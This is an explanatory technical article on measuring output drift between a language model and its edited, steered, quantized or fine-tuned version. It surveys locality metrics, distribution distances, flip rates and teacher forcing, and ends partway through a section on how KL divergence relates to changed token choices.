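# Output drift as a measure of unintended change in edited and steered models

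## What is output drift in an altered model?

Output drift is the difference between a language model's predictions before and after someone alters it, measured on the same inputs. Researchers use it to look for unintended changes in the model's behaviour.

In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) changed some of the weights of GPT-2-medium, a language model with 355 million parameters, so that it would place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris. They chose a false fact because the model could only have got it from the edit. The edit succeeded, but when the text mentioned the Louvre, the edited model also completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome" and gave higher scores to words associated with Rome, such as "Vatican". A test of only the Louvre's location would have counted the edit as a success, and the usual test for side effects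 would have missed the problem because its prompts did not mention the Louvre.

An intervention is a deliberate change to a trained model, such as the Louvre edit. The reference model is the model before the intervention, the altered model is the model after it, and the probe set is the fixed collection of inputs used to compare them.

### From a prompt to a prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, usually tens of thousands of them. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

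p(w) = exp(z_w) / Σ_v exp(z_v)

Here z_w is the logit of token w, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The resulting probabilities form the next-token distribution. To produce text, the software around the model picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the prompt and runs the model again.

Because the probabilities must sum to one, no token's probability can change alone. If an edit raises only the logit of "Rome", every other token's probability falls by the same proportion. The distribution can also change a lot without changing the most probable token. Suppose that after "Obama was born in", the reference model gives "Hawaii" a probability of 0.50 and "Rome" 0.01, while the altered model gives them 0.35 and 0.30. Always choosing the most probable token gives "Hawaii" from both models, so comparing those outputs would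 miss the change, but sampling from the altered model produces "Rome" 30% of the time.

When a model generates a longer text, each token it chooses becomes part of the prompt for the next one, so a single early difference can lead the two models to write quite different paragraphs, even if their predictions would be almost the same given the same words. For this reason, many measurements of drift compare the models on fixed text.

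### Ways of altering a trained model

The Louvre edit used ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which belongs to a family of locate-then-edit methods. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, describe how these methods work. The "locate" step intervenes on the model's hidden states, the internal vectors it computes for each token, to find the token and the layer that most strongly determine the factual answer. The token is often the last one in the subject's name, and the layer is often a feed-forward block, or MLP (multilayer perceptron). The "edit" step adds a correction Δ to that layer's weight matrix W. Many of the methods choose the Δ that minimises some variant of

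Σᵢ ‖(W + Δ)kᵢ − mᵢ‖² + λ Σⱼ ‖Δkⱼ‖²

The vector kᵢ is the input to W when the model processes the subject of the edit, and mᵢ is the output W would have to produce for the model to give the new answer. The vectors kⱼ come from a sample of other facts, and the sum over j penalises any change in the layer's outputs for them. The constant λ sets the trade-off between making the edit succeed and preserving those outputs.

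The method's penalty guards against side effects, but only for a sample of facts inside one layer, and the minimisation balances protecting those facts against making the edit. A small value of the penalty makes a small change in the model's outputs likely but doesn't guarantee it, so someone still has to measure the outputs. ROME applies its correction to a single layer. Its successor, MEMIT (Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer), spreads the correction over several layers and can insert thousands of facts at once.

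Activation steering leaves the weights alone and changes the hidden activations while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation vector at some layer, v is a direction that represents a behaviour, and α is the strength. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) compute v as the difference between the average activations on prompts that express a behaviour, such as concision, and on prompts that suppress it. They scale the added vector to suit the layer and apply it at every token of the prompt and the answer. Steering is convenient to study because setting α to zero gives back the reference model, and one can then raise α gradually and observe what else changes.

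Compression reduces the memory or computation a model needs to run. Quantization stores the model's numbers in fewer bits, pruning removes some of its weights, and layer dropping removes whole layers. Engineers who compress a model want its behaviour to stay the same, so all the drift counts as a side effect. This makes unintended change easier to measure than in editing or steering, where it has to be separated from the intended change. Much of the best evidence on how drift relates to accuracy therefore comes from compression.

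Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new examples. It can adjust every weight, or only some small added matrices, as in LoRA (low-rank adaptation). It serves mostly as a baseline for the more targeted methods. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests 23 methods on the same two models, comparing activation steering with fine-tuning, LoRA and plain prompting. Without such a comparison, it is hard to tell whether a side effect comes from steering in particular or from changing the model's behaviour by any means.

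### Which inputs should change?

An edit should change some answers and leave others alone. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, give the example of a model that still names Theresa May as the British prime minister. The edit is meant to change the model's answer to "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" to Boris Johnson. It should also change the answer to related inputs, such as "Who is the UK PM?" Any change in the answer to an unrelated input, such as which team Messi plays for, is a side effect.

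*A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (2023) uses "reliability" for success on the target input and "generality" for success on related inputs. It uses "locality", which many papers call "specificity", for the degree to which an edit leaves behaviour on unrelated inputs unchanged. Mitchell and colleagues report that fine-tuning on one corrected example tends to overfit, which damages both locality and generality.

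The border between related and unrelated inputs is less clear than the Messi example suggests. Mitchell and colleagues draw their unrelated inputs at random, because a random question very probably has nothing to do with the edit. CounterFact, the dataset behind much of the work on ROME, instead uses inputs that are close to the edit but should not change with it. If an edit changes one person's employer from the Illinois Institute of Technology to MIT, the test prompt is about someone else who works at the Illinois institute, whose employer should stay the same. Such prompts are harder to pass than random ones, and probably more informative. The terms are easy to confuse, because Mitchell and colleagues use "equivalence neighborhood" for the inputs that should change with an edit, whereas CounterFact's "neighborhood prompts" are inputs that should not.

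For some inputs, neither approach settles whether the output should change. An edit that names a new prime minister should presumably also change the answer to "Who lives at 10 Downing Street?", though that question does not paraphrase the one in the edit. If it appears in a probe set of unrelated questions, a model that has updated consistently will seem to have a side effect.

Steering makes it even harder to separate intended from unintended change by prompt, because the added vector acts on every input. It makes more sense to sort by behaviour. Ong and colleagues call the effect on the steered behaviour the self-effect and the effect on any other behaviour a cross-effect, and they count cross-effects as side effects. Suppose someone steers a model towards concision, and it then gives a shorter but wrong answer to an arithmetic question. The intended brevity and the unintended error both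 make the altered model's text differ from the reference model's.

A drift score measures all of these changes in the same way, as the size of the difference between two models' outputs on a probe set. Whether that difference is damage depends on what the probe set contains and what the intervention was for. For example, a large score is desirable on the UK PM question but not on the Messi question.

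### The right answer or the same answer

Whether an altered model's answers are right is a separate question from whether they match the reference model's answers. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) call measures of correctness "capability metrics" and measures of sameness "distance metrics". Capability metrics include accuracy and perplexity, which summarises how much probability a model gives to the words of a real text. Distance metrics include the divergence between the two models' probability distributions and the share of answers that change.

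A model's outputs can drift without much change in its accuracy. When Dutta and colleagues compressed chat models with six quantization schemes, accuracy changed by no more than about 2%, but under some schemes up to 13.6% of the answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Accuracy also stays the same when one wrong answer replaces another, or when the model gives the same right answer with half its former confidence. An intervention that only corrects mistakes also produces drift, but it improves accuracy.

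Dutta and colleagues emphasize a compressed model's distance from the original because users expect a drop-in replacement. The same argument applies to an edited model on inputs unrelated to the edit, where the goal is to leave the model's behavior unchanged, including its errors. Most definitions of locality have followed this reasoning. *Editable Neural Networks* (Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues, 2020) defines locality by the number of predictions that change on a control set of inputs, which is a distance.

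Studies have often measured something other than output drift. Sinitsin and colleagues compared ways of editing an image classifier and reported locality as the change in its test error, which is a capability metric. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) describes locality success as the model's accuracy on a set of unrelated facts. Such a score is a proxy for unchanged outputs only if the reference model got those facts right.

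Liu and colleagues tested whether an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct gives the answers expected by ZsRE, a widely used question-answering dataset. They asked it 2,000 questions from the dataset's locality portion and had another model judge the responses. About 33% agreed with the dataset's answers. On the other two thirds, the model had no correct knowledge for an edit to preserve or destroy. Even when the model knew the answer, it almost never used the dataset's exact wording. For example, "MIT" fails a strict test that expects "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". They propose to stop using the dataset's answers and define specificity as the deviation between the model's behaviour before and after the edit. This seems right for the purpose, though it doesn't measure whether the old behaviour was any good.

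In work on steering, Yang and colleagues score the steered and unsteered models on the same prompts, for qualities such as fluency, knowledge and safety, and take the difference between the two averages. This compares the altered model with its reference model, but a prompt on which steering helps can cancel one on which it hurts. The result therefore behaves more like a change in accuracy than like a distance.

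### Other meanings and earlier versions

"Output drift" has other meanings in engineering. IBM's *Output drift evaluation metric* (2025) describes a score for monitoring deployed systems that compares the distribution of a model's predictions on its training data with that on production data. There the inputs change while the model stays the same, which is the reverse of the situation with an edited or steered model. People also use the phrase for run-to-run variation, where an unaltered model responds differently to the same prompt on different occasions. That variation matters for altered models only as a source of noise.

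The idea of comparing two models prediction by prediction is older than language-model editing. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) traces it to work from 2004. In *Launch and Iterate* (2016), Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues gave the name churn to the share of examples on which a classifier and its replacement predict different classes. They argued that needless changes disorient users, break downstream systems and make it harder to show that the new version is better. Measuring churn doesn't require correct answers, so a company can run both versions on a billion unlabelled examples and look only at the ones where they disagree. In *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024), Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues add the case of a borrower whom the old model would have approved and the new one rejects, even though the new one is more accurate on average.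 They include quantizing weights among the updates that can cause such changes.

Churn between retrained models mixes the effect of any deliberate change with the effect of randomness in training. *Locally Adaptive Label Smoothing for Predictive Churn* (2021) points out that training the same model twice, varying only the random starting weights and the order of the data, produces models with similar accuracy that disagree on many predictions. An edited or steered model starts from the reference model's weights, so this source of disagreement is absent and the drift is easier to attribute to the intervention.

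Research on compression produced a similar measure in 2021. *Beyond Preserved Accuracy* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) examined how "loyal" compressed versions of BERT, an earlier language model, were to the original. Label loyalty is the share of inputs on which the two models give the same label, and probability loyalty measures how closely their probabilities agree. One pruned version scored 84.2% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, against 84.5% for the original, but gave a different label on 6.7% of the inputs. Three years later, Dutta and colleagues believed they were the first to identify answers that flip under compression while accuracy holds. The loyalty scores had already shown a good part of this effect, though Dutta and colleagues did far more to document and explain it.

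## How is output drift computed?

Most measures of drift compare the next-token distributions of the reference model and the altered model, given the same preceding text. Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, A, B and C. At position 1, the reference model gives them probabilities of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the altered model gives (0.4, 0.45, 0.15). At position 2, the reference model gives (0.9, 0.06, 0.04) and the altered model gives (0.8, 0.12, 0.08). The probability of A falls by 0.1 at both positions, but B overtakes A only at position 1.

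In the formulas below, p(v) is the reference model's probability for token v, q(v) is the altered model's, and each sum is over every token v in the vocabulary.

### Distances between two distributions

Papers and leaderboards on compressed models usually report KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence), as Felicio notes in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026):

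KL(p‖q) = Σ_v p(v) ln(p(v) / q(v))

Each term is the reference model's probability for a token multiplied by the natural log of that probability divided by the altered model's. At position 1, the terms for A, B and C are 0.11157, −0.12164 and 0.05754, which add up to 0.047 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. B's term is negative because B became more probable, but the total is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. A total of 0.047 means that, for tokens sampled from the reference model, the altered model's probability is on geometric average about 5% lower than the reference model's.

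KL divergence has no upper limit. If the altered model gives almost no probability to a token the reference model considers plausible, that one term can outweigh all the others, and a probability of exactly zero makes the sum infinite. Near-zero probabilities are common in heavily quantized models, so Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy is Not Enough*, use two measures with a fixed range. One is total variation:

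TV(p, q) = ½ Σ_v |p(v) − q(v)|

Total variation runs from 0 to 1 and gives the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The value is 0.15 at position 1 and 0.10 at position 2. If each model draws a token at random from its own distribution, total variation is also the lowest possible probability that the two tokens differ, however the draws are coordinated. The measure depends only on how much probability moved. A token that falls from 0.50 to 0.40 counts the same as one that falls from 0.10 to zero, although the altered model can no longer produce the second token.

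The other is Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with their average m = ½(p + q):

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

Since m(v) is at least half of p(v) and at least half of q(v), no ratio in the sum can exceed 2. With base-2 logarithms, the result stays between 0 and 1 bit. The two positions score 0.017 and 0.014 bits.

Hellinger distance is rarer in reports on language models. It compares the square roots of the probabilities:

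H(p, q) = √(½ Σ_v (√p(v) − √q(v))²)

It also runs from 0 to 1. Taking square roots gives more weight to changes in small probabilities. At position 2, B's rise from 0.06 to 0.12 adds more than three times as much to the sum as A's fall from 0.9 to 0.8.

None of the four distances shows which tokens gained or lost probability, or whether the most probable token changed. For example, the Hellinger distance is similar at positions 1 and 2 (0.110 and 0.100), but the most probable token changed at only one of them.

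### Counting changed choices

The flip rate over T positions counts exactly those changes:

flip rate = (1/T) Σ_t 1[argmax p_t ≠ argmax q_t]

The bracket equals 1 when the two models have different top tokens at position t and 0 otherwise, so the example has a flip rate of 50%. The flip rate is the relevant measure for greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token.

The flip rate doesn't measure the size of the change. At position 2, A could fall from 0.9 to 0.51 without a flip, but where two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny change is enough to cause one. Deiseroth, Meuer and colleagues (2023) prove an extreme case in *Divergent Token Metrics*. If a model's top two tokens are almost tied at every position, raising the second one's logit by slightly more than the gap changes every greedy choice, while the model's perplexity on a given text can change by an arbitrarily small amount.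 The number of flips a given divergence produces therefore depends on how many near-ties the text contains.

Top-k overlap extends the comparison to more candidates:

overlap_k = |S_k(p) ∩ S_k(q)| / k

S_k is the set of a model's k most probable tokens. With k = 1, the average overlap is one minus the flip rate. With k = 2, the overlap in the example is 100% at both positions, because A and B are the top two tokens for both models and the measure leaves out their order and probabilities. Liu and colleagues propose top-k overlap for edited models because a percentage is easier to interpret than a KL value. They report both measures, which can rank editing methods differently. On ZsRE, WISE had a much higher KL divergence than MEMIT (1.75 against 0.59), but it also kept the same top token on more of the queries (53.1% against 46.0%).

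Correctness flips need a known right answer for each of the N questions:

correctness flips = (right-to-wrong + wrong-to-right) / N

Suppose position 1 is a multiple-choice question. The reference model answers A and the altered model answers B. If A is right, this is a right-to-wrong flip, and if B is right, it is a wrong-to-right flip. If C is right, both answers are wrong and the change doesn't count. Dutta and colleagues leave out wrong-to-wrong changes for two reasons. On open-ended questions, two models rarely produce exactly the same wrong string, so counting every mismatch would inflate the score. They also suggest that on multiple-choice questions, users may care less about a change from one wrong answer to another.

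Counting changes from one wrong answer to another would raise the flip counts reported by Dutta and colleagues by 19% on HellaSwag, 41% on ARC and 43% on MMLU, all of which are multiple-choice benchmarks. It would make no difference on questions with two options, where a wrong answer can only change to the right one, so it is risky to compare correctness flips between benchmarks with different numbers of options. For measuring unintended change, the case for counting wrong-to-wrong changes seems stronger than Dutta and colleagues allow, since a new wrong answer is still new behaviour.

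*Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports correctness flips separately as "drops" (right to wrong) and "leapfrogs" (wrong to right). Their sum gives the amount of change, and leapfrogs minus drops, divided by N, gives the change in accuracy.

The table gives the main measures for the example.

| Measure | Range | Position 1 | Position 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
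| KL divergence (nats) | 0 to ∞ | 0.047 | 0.037 | 0.042 |
| Total variation | 0 to 1 | 0.150 | 0.100 | 0.125 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence (bits) | 0 to 1 | 0.017 | 0.014 | 0.016 |
| Hellinger distance | 0 to 1 | 0.110 | 0.100 | 0.105 |
| Flip rate | 0 to 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Top-2 overlap | 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

### Teacher forcing and free generation

In the example, both models predict the token at position 2 after the same token at position 1. This is teacher forcing, in which both models read the same fixed text and we compare their next-token predictions at each position.

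In free generation, each model continues from its own words. With greedy decoding, the reference model writes A at position 1 and the altered model writes B. The altered model then makes its next prediction after B, so it never computes the distribution it would predict after A, (0.8, 0.12, 0.08). If the texts differ at position 2 or any later position, the intervention may have changed that prediction too, or the altered model may just be continuing sensibly from different words.

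*Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) keeps the weights fixed to isolate the effect of continuing from a different word. It ran one model on the same prompts in batches of 1 and 32, which changes only the rounding in the arithmetic. On all three prompts, chosen for their margins, a greedy token changed within 4 to 14 steps, and 91 to 119 of the 128 tokens differed. With higher-precision arithmetic, none of the three texts diverged. Three selected prompts can't establish how often this happens, but they show that a very small change in the probabilities can replace most of a text.

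The share of texts that differ also depends on how long they are. *Vega-Fafnir* (2026) compares ordinary greedy decoding with a faster method that checks four tokens per pass, again with the same model. Of 150 outputs, 32% had diverged by token 64 and 60% by token 128. The share would rise similarly, from 47% to 72%, if each token had an independent 1% chance of flipping. A claim that an intervention changed 60% of outputs is therefore hard to interpret without knowing their length.

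When the intervention is larger, the texts may diverge almost at once. In *Precision on Demand* (2026), a low-precision version of a small model wrote solutions to 150 problems, and the median solution first differed from the high-precision version's at token 2. Because nearly all of a typical solution came after that point, the study had to measure KL divergence and flips on the high-precision model's text to see how drift varied within a solution.

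Teacher forcing can still locate the point where two greedy texts would separate. In Deiseroth and colleagues' method, the reference model first generates a continuation greedily. The altered model then processes that text in a single pass, and the first position where its top token differs from the reference token is the "first divergent token". Free greedy generation would split at the same position because both models would have produced identical text up to there. The total number of positions where the tokens differ is the number of corrections the altered model would need to reproduce the reference text. Deiseroth and colleagues used the first divergent token to compare two partly quantized versions of Llama-2-7B with nearly equal perplexities, 5.490 and 5.489. On average, one diverged from the original model after 54 tokens and the other after 72.

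Teacher forcing is also much faster, since a model can process a whole text in one pass but needs a separate pass for each token it generates. In *PRISM* (2026), scoring the answers in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, took 8.9 seconds on a single graphics card, while generating solutions took 556.7 seconds.

The disadvantage of teacher forcing is that it returns the altered model to the given text after every token. It shows how often the model would depart from that text but not what it would write afterward. An altered model that would make one bad choice and never recover can get the same score as one that would make a harmless substitution and continue normally.

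The result also depends on where the fixed text comes from. Felicio mostly uses the reference model's own greedy output. When chat models continued raw Wikipedia text this way, almost every text from the Gemma models fell into a loop, repeating more than half of its four-token sequences. Felicio discarded those texts. A given amount of divergence produced far fewer flips on them than usual, presumably because a loop is easy to continue.

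If the fixed text is a random sample from the reference model, teacher forcing has a further use, because it then estimates the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over whole texts:

KL(texts) = E_{y∼p} Σ_t KL(p(· | y_<t) ‖ q(· | y_<t))

Here y is a text drawn from the reference model and y_<t is the part before position t. A simpler estimate uses only the log ratio for the token drawn, but it is noisy. Drawing B at position 1 would contribute ln(0.3/0.45) = −0.41, although the true divergence there is 0.047. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) proves that computing the full KL divergence at each step gives the same expected value as the simpler estimate and never a larger variance. This result doesn't apply to greedy output or Wikipedia passages, because they are not random samples from the reference model. KL divergence on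 those texts measures drift only on those texts.

### Which positions count, and how to average them

Liu and colleagues score only the last position of each prompt, where the model predicts the first token of its answer. They leave out the rest of the answer because earlier tokens help the model predict later ones. For example, a model is likely to follow "Massachusetts" with "Institute of Technology" whatever the question was. They found that, under teacher forcing, unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct predicted 40.6% of the answer tokens correctly on ZsRE questions it could answer and 37.6% on questions it could not.

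Liu and colleagues acknowledge that measuring drift at a single position misses longer-range effects. It also provides little information when the answer begins with a word like "The", because both models may predict that word but differ in what follows.

Qamar and colleagues also take one reading per prompt, over the whole vocabulary, just after the word "Answer:". In their tests on PIQA, a benchmark about everyday physical reasoning, 4-bit quantization of the model Teuken-7B gave a total variation of 0.56 but only 4.84% correctness flips. Total variation covered every possible next token, while the benchmark answer depended on which of two complete options had the higher probability under the model. A lot of probability can move between possible first tokens without changing which option is more probable.

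Scoring every position includes the prompt, which the altered model never has to generate. A long prompt on which the models' predictions agree can then dilute a large difference in a short answer. Nikolić and colleagues therefore also compute a response-only version, in which the models receive the whole prompt but only their predictions of response tokens count.

Papers then average the results in different ways. Nikolić and colleagues pool all response tokens, so long responses count for more. Dutta and colleagues average first over the tokens of each answer option, then over the options, then over the questions, so each question counts equally. Suppose one response has 10 tokens with a KL divergence of 0.5 each, and another has 90 tokens with 0.01 each. Pooling the tokens gives an average of 0.059, while averaging within each response first gives 0.255.

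A mean also doesn't show how evenly the drift is spread across positions. The mean KL divergence is 0.037 both for a hundred positions like position 2 and for 99 unchanged positions plus one with a divergence of 3.7. The mean total variation is 0.10 in the first case but at most 0.01 in the second, because a single position adds at most 1 to the sum. Felicio found that the drift of compressed models on GSM8K is closer to the second pattern, with most tokens nearly certain and a few accounting for most of the divergence, while on ordinary prose it is more evenly spread. Nikolić and colleagues also compute the median and the 90th and 99th percentiles, which help to distinguish the two cases.

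### The direction of KL and the size of the vocabulary

KL divergence isn't symmetric. The forward direction, KL(p‖q), weights the differences in log probability by the reference model's probabilities, while the reverse, KL(q‖p), weights them by the altered model's. In the example, the reverse values are 0.050 and 0.044, close to the forward ones. Felicio and Nikolić et al. both use the forward direction because they want to know what happens to the predictions to which the reference model gave high probability.

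The direction of the KL divergence matters more when an improbable token becomes probable, as an unwanted "Rome" does after a faulty edit. In the earlier example, the reference model gave "Hawaii" a probability of 0.50 and "Rome" 0.01 after "Obama was born in", and the altered model gave them 0.35 and 0.30. Treating the rest of the vocabulary as one token, the forward KL divergence is 0.31 and the reverse is 0.78. If the two models swapped roles, so that the intervention had suppressed "Rome", the forward value would be 0.78. Forward KL divergence is more sensitive to tokens the model has stopped predicting than to tokens it has started predicting. For edits that may spread a new answer to unrelated prompts, it makes sense to report both directions, or a symmetric measure such as total variation.

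Storage is another practical constraint. The vocabulary of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, one of the models that Nikolić and colleagues tested, has 248,320 tokens, and saving one full distribution takes about 485 kilobytes. A million positions take roughly 500 gigabytes. Keeping only the 60 most probable tokens at each position reduces this to under half a gigabyte, but the computation must still account for the probability of the discarded tokens.

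Felicio keeps the reference model's top 64 tokens and merges all the others into a "tail" token. Merging can hide shifts in probability among the merged tokens, and Qamar and colleagues prove that it never increases total variation or Jensen–Shannon divergence. At position 1 of the example, merging B and C lowers total variation from 0.15 to 0.10, because C's loss cancels part of B's gain. With 64 tokens kept, merging usually makes a negligible difference. In Felicio's check, the median full-vocabulary KL divergence was 1.003 times the value computed with the tail token, although in 5% of cases it was at least 1.11 times as large.

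Nikolić and colleagues drop the tail instead. They take each model's own top k tokens and rescale their probabilities to sum to one. If one of the reference model's top tokens is missing from the altered model's set, they assign it a log probability of −10 to keep the sum finite. In the example with k = 2, this gives 0.048 at position 1, almost the full value, and 0.025 at position 2, where the full value is 0.037. With k = 1, the result would be 10 nats at position 1 and zero at position 2. They use k between 20 and 60, where a missing token usually has a small probability, but their values and Felicio's still aren't interchangeable.

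### Comparing whole texts

Some models are available only through a service that returns text without full probabilities, and some side effects, such as a change of tone, show up only over several sentences. In both cases, one has to compare the text the models generate.

A common lexical measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of different words that two texts share divided by the number that appear in either:

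J(X, Y) = |X ∩ Y| / |X ∪ Y|

Jaccard similarity runs from 0 to 1, and drift is one minus the similarity. Suppose the reference model writes "The Louvre is in Paris". If an altered model writes "The Louvre is in Rome", the two texts share four of their six distinct words, so the similarity is 0.67. If it writes "You can find the Louvre in Paris", they share four of eight, so the similarity is 0.50. The harmless paraphrase therefore counts as more drift than the false statement. Jaccard similarity also ignores word order, so "Rome is north of Naples" and "Naples is north of Rome" have a similarity of 1.

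Ordinary sampling produces many such paraphrases. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) repeatedly sent the same prompts to an unaltered GPT-4o-mini at a temperature of 0.7, which lets the model pick less probable tokens. Almost every answer was worded differently, and the average Jaccard similarity between answers to the same prompt was 0.52. Nicholson calls lexical measures a conservative lower bound on behavioural drift, but also notes that they can overestimate it by counting harmless paraphrase. The overestimation point seems right, and if so, lexical measures can't be a lower bound, because they can count a change in wording as drift when behaviour hasn't changed.

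Semantic measures try to compare meaning. One way is to have an embedding model turn each text into a vector, e(X), and to measure the angle between the vectors:

d(X, Y) = 1 − e(X)·e(Y) / (‖e(X)‖ ‖e(Y)‖)

The distance ranges from 0 for vectors that point the same way to 2 for opposite ones. A paraphrase should score low, but two long answers that differ only in a number or a "not" may also score low, depending on what the embedding model represents. For factual questions, it is often simpler to extract the answer from each text and compare those, which leaves out differences in wording.

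The other way is to have a person or another model score each text for some behaviour, such as helpfulness or refusal, and to compare the scores:

mean change = (1/N) Σ_i (s(Y_i) − s(X_i))

X_i and Y_i are the two models' responses to prompt i, and s is the judge's score. Dutta and colleagues used this method on compressed models, with GPT-4 judging responses to MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions. The range depends on the judge's scale, and the measure misses differences in anything the judge wasn't asked about. Gains on some prompts can also cancel losses on others, as in Yang and colleagues' comparisons of steered models. Averaging the absolute differences |s(Y_i) − s(X_i)| prevents this, but it also counts any inconsistency in the judge's scoring as drift.

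## How many changed predictions does a given amount of drift imply?

It is hard to tell from a KL divergence of 0.01 nats alone how often an altered model would choose a different token. Dutta and colleagues reported in 2024 that KL divergence and correctness flips tend to rise together, but they gave no way to convert one into the other. Felicio looked for a conversion by measuring drift and flips at the same positions in 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters.

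The copies came from nine families of perturbation. Three quantize the weights (simple rounding, GPTQ and AWQ) and three prune them (magnitude pruning, Wanda and SparseGPT). Of the other three, one quantizes the cache of intermediate results that a model keeps for earlier tokens, one removes whole layers, and one adds random noise to the weights. The text came from five corpora: GSM8K problems, MMLU questions, a mixture of GSM8K with MMLU in Portuguese translation, Wikipedia excerpts continued by the models, and Wikipedia excerpts with their real continuations. Felicio scored every copy under teacher forcing. Not every model ran on every corpus, so there were 54 model-corpus pairs. Felicio treats these pairs, not the 802 copies, as the independent observations, because copies of one model on one text share the same near-ties.

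Total variation turned out to be close to the flip rate. The median ratio of flips to total variation was 1.05, and 95% of the copies had a ratio between 0.89 and 1.29. An average total variation of 0.02 therefore implies that about 2.1% of the top tokens changed, with a likely range of 1.8% to 2.6%. For KL divergence, the relation is approximately

flip rate ≈ κ √KL

The coefficient κ ranged from 0.130 to 0.565, depending on the model and the corpus. The square root of 0.01 is 0.1, so a KL of 0.01 nats can mean that 1.3% to 5.7% of token choices changed.

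### Where the square root comes from

At position 1 of the earlier example, the reference model gives A, B and C probabilities of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Suppose an intervention raises B's logit by a small amount ε and leaves the other two alone. The margin between A and B, in log probability, starts at ln(0.5/0.3) = 0.51 nats. Softmax subtracts the same normalising constant from every logit, so the margin shrinks by exactly ε. The KL divergence is

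KL = ln(0.7 + 0.3e^ε) − 0.3ε ≈ ½ × 0.3 × 0.7 × ε²

The terms proportional to ε cancel because KL divergence is at its minimum of zero when nothing has changed, so a small shift has only a second-order effect. The KL is 0.0011 nats at ε = 0.1 and 0.0043 at ε = 0.2. Doubling the shift doubles the movement of the margin and multiplies the KL by about four, while total variation about doubles, from 0.021 to 0.044. KL also grows with the square of the shift when every logit moves. For small shifts Δz, it is about half the variance of Δz, weighted by the reference model's probabilities.

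The next step is to count flips over a whole text. A token flips if the intervention moves its margin towards zero by more than the margin's size. Suppose 2% of positions have margins below 0.1 nats, spread evenly over that range, and the intervention moves every margin by 0.1 nats. If half the shifts favour the runner-up, 1% of the tokens flip. If the margins are equally dense a little further out, a shift of 0.2 nats flips 2%. In general,

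flip rate ≈ ½ × ρ × (average size of the margin shift)

where ρ is the share of positions per nat of margin, close to zero. Flips grow in proportion to the shift and KL in proportion to its square, so flips grow as the square root of KL.

The factor of ½ assumes that interventions narrow margins as often as they widen them. Felicio found that 50.4% of the shifts at narrow-margin positions were towards a flip in the median altered model. The fitted exponents were also close to ½, averaging between 0.48 and 0.53 depending on the corpus. Within a model-corpus pair, the nine families followed almost the same curve. Layer removal departed from it most, producing on average 5.5% fewer flips than the curve fitted to the other families predicted.

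The square-root estimate of the flip rate works best when drift is between 0.001 and 0.25 nats, which covers most quantization down to about 4 bits. Above 1 nat, it underestimates flips by around a fifth. It fails with 2-bit weights because nearly every token changes, so the flip rate can't keep growing with drift.

When drift is reduced, KL divergence falls by a larger proportion than the number of changed tokens. Google released versions of its Gemma-3 models trained to withstand 4-bit quantization. Once quantized, they had 29% to 57% of the KL divergence of ordinary Gemma-3 models rounded to the same format, but 55% to 77% as many changed tokens.

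llama.cpp's *Perplexity*, a documentation page for a program that runs quantized models, provides figures for an independent check. It reports the KL and the share of positions where the top token stayed the same for two Llama models on Wikipedia text. The last column divides the flip rate by the square root of KL.

| Model | Format | KL (nats) | Flip rate | Flip rate / √KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
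| Llama 2 7B | q8_0 (about 8 bits) | 0.0004 | 1.2% | 0.60 |
| Llama 2 7B | q6_K (about 6 bits) | 0.0021 | 2.5% | 0.54 |
| Llama 2 7B | q4_K_M (about 4 bits) | 0.0127 | 5.3% | 0.47 |
| Llama 2 7B | q2_K (2 to 3 bits) | 0.1089 | 14.4% | 0.44 |
| Llama 3 8B | q8_0 (about 8 bits) | 0.0014 | 2.3% | 0.63 |
| Llama 3 8B | q6_K (about 6 bits) | 0.0055 | 4.0% | 0.54 |
| Llama 3 8B | q4_K_M (about 4 bits) | 0.0313 | 8.1% | 0.46 |
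| Llama 3 8B | q2_K (2 to 3 bits) | 0.4451 | 28.9% | 0.43 |

For Llama 3 8B, KL rises 329-fold from the first format to the last, while flips rise 12-fold, less than the 18-fold rise an exact square root would give. Felicio also found exponents slightly below ½ on Wikipedia text, with a typical coefficient of 0.46, in the middle of the table's values. The smallest KL values are the least reliable because the program rounds the reference model's logits when storing them, which alone produces a KL of 0.0006 for Llama 3 8B. Low-precision arithmetic can also create exact ties between tokens, which add flips when the drift is small.

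### Why the same KL can mean more or fewer flips

The derivation relates flips to the square root of KL at each position, but reports usually give KL averaged over all positions, and the square root of an average isn't the same as the average of the square roots.

Two texts with the same average KL can have different numbers of flipped predictions. Suppose both average 0.01 nats. In the first, the KL is 0.01 at every position, so its square root averages 0.1. In the second, the KL is 0.1 at a tenth of the positions and zero elsewhere, so its square root is 0.32 at those positions and averages 0.032 over the whole text. We would expect about a third as many flips in the second text.

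Felicio measures this effect with the factor

J = (average of √KL over positions) / √(average KL)

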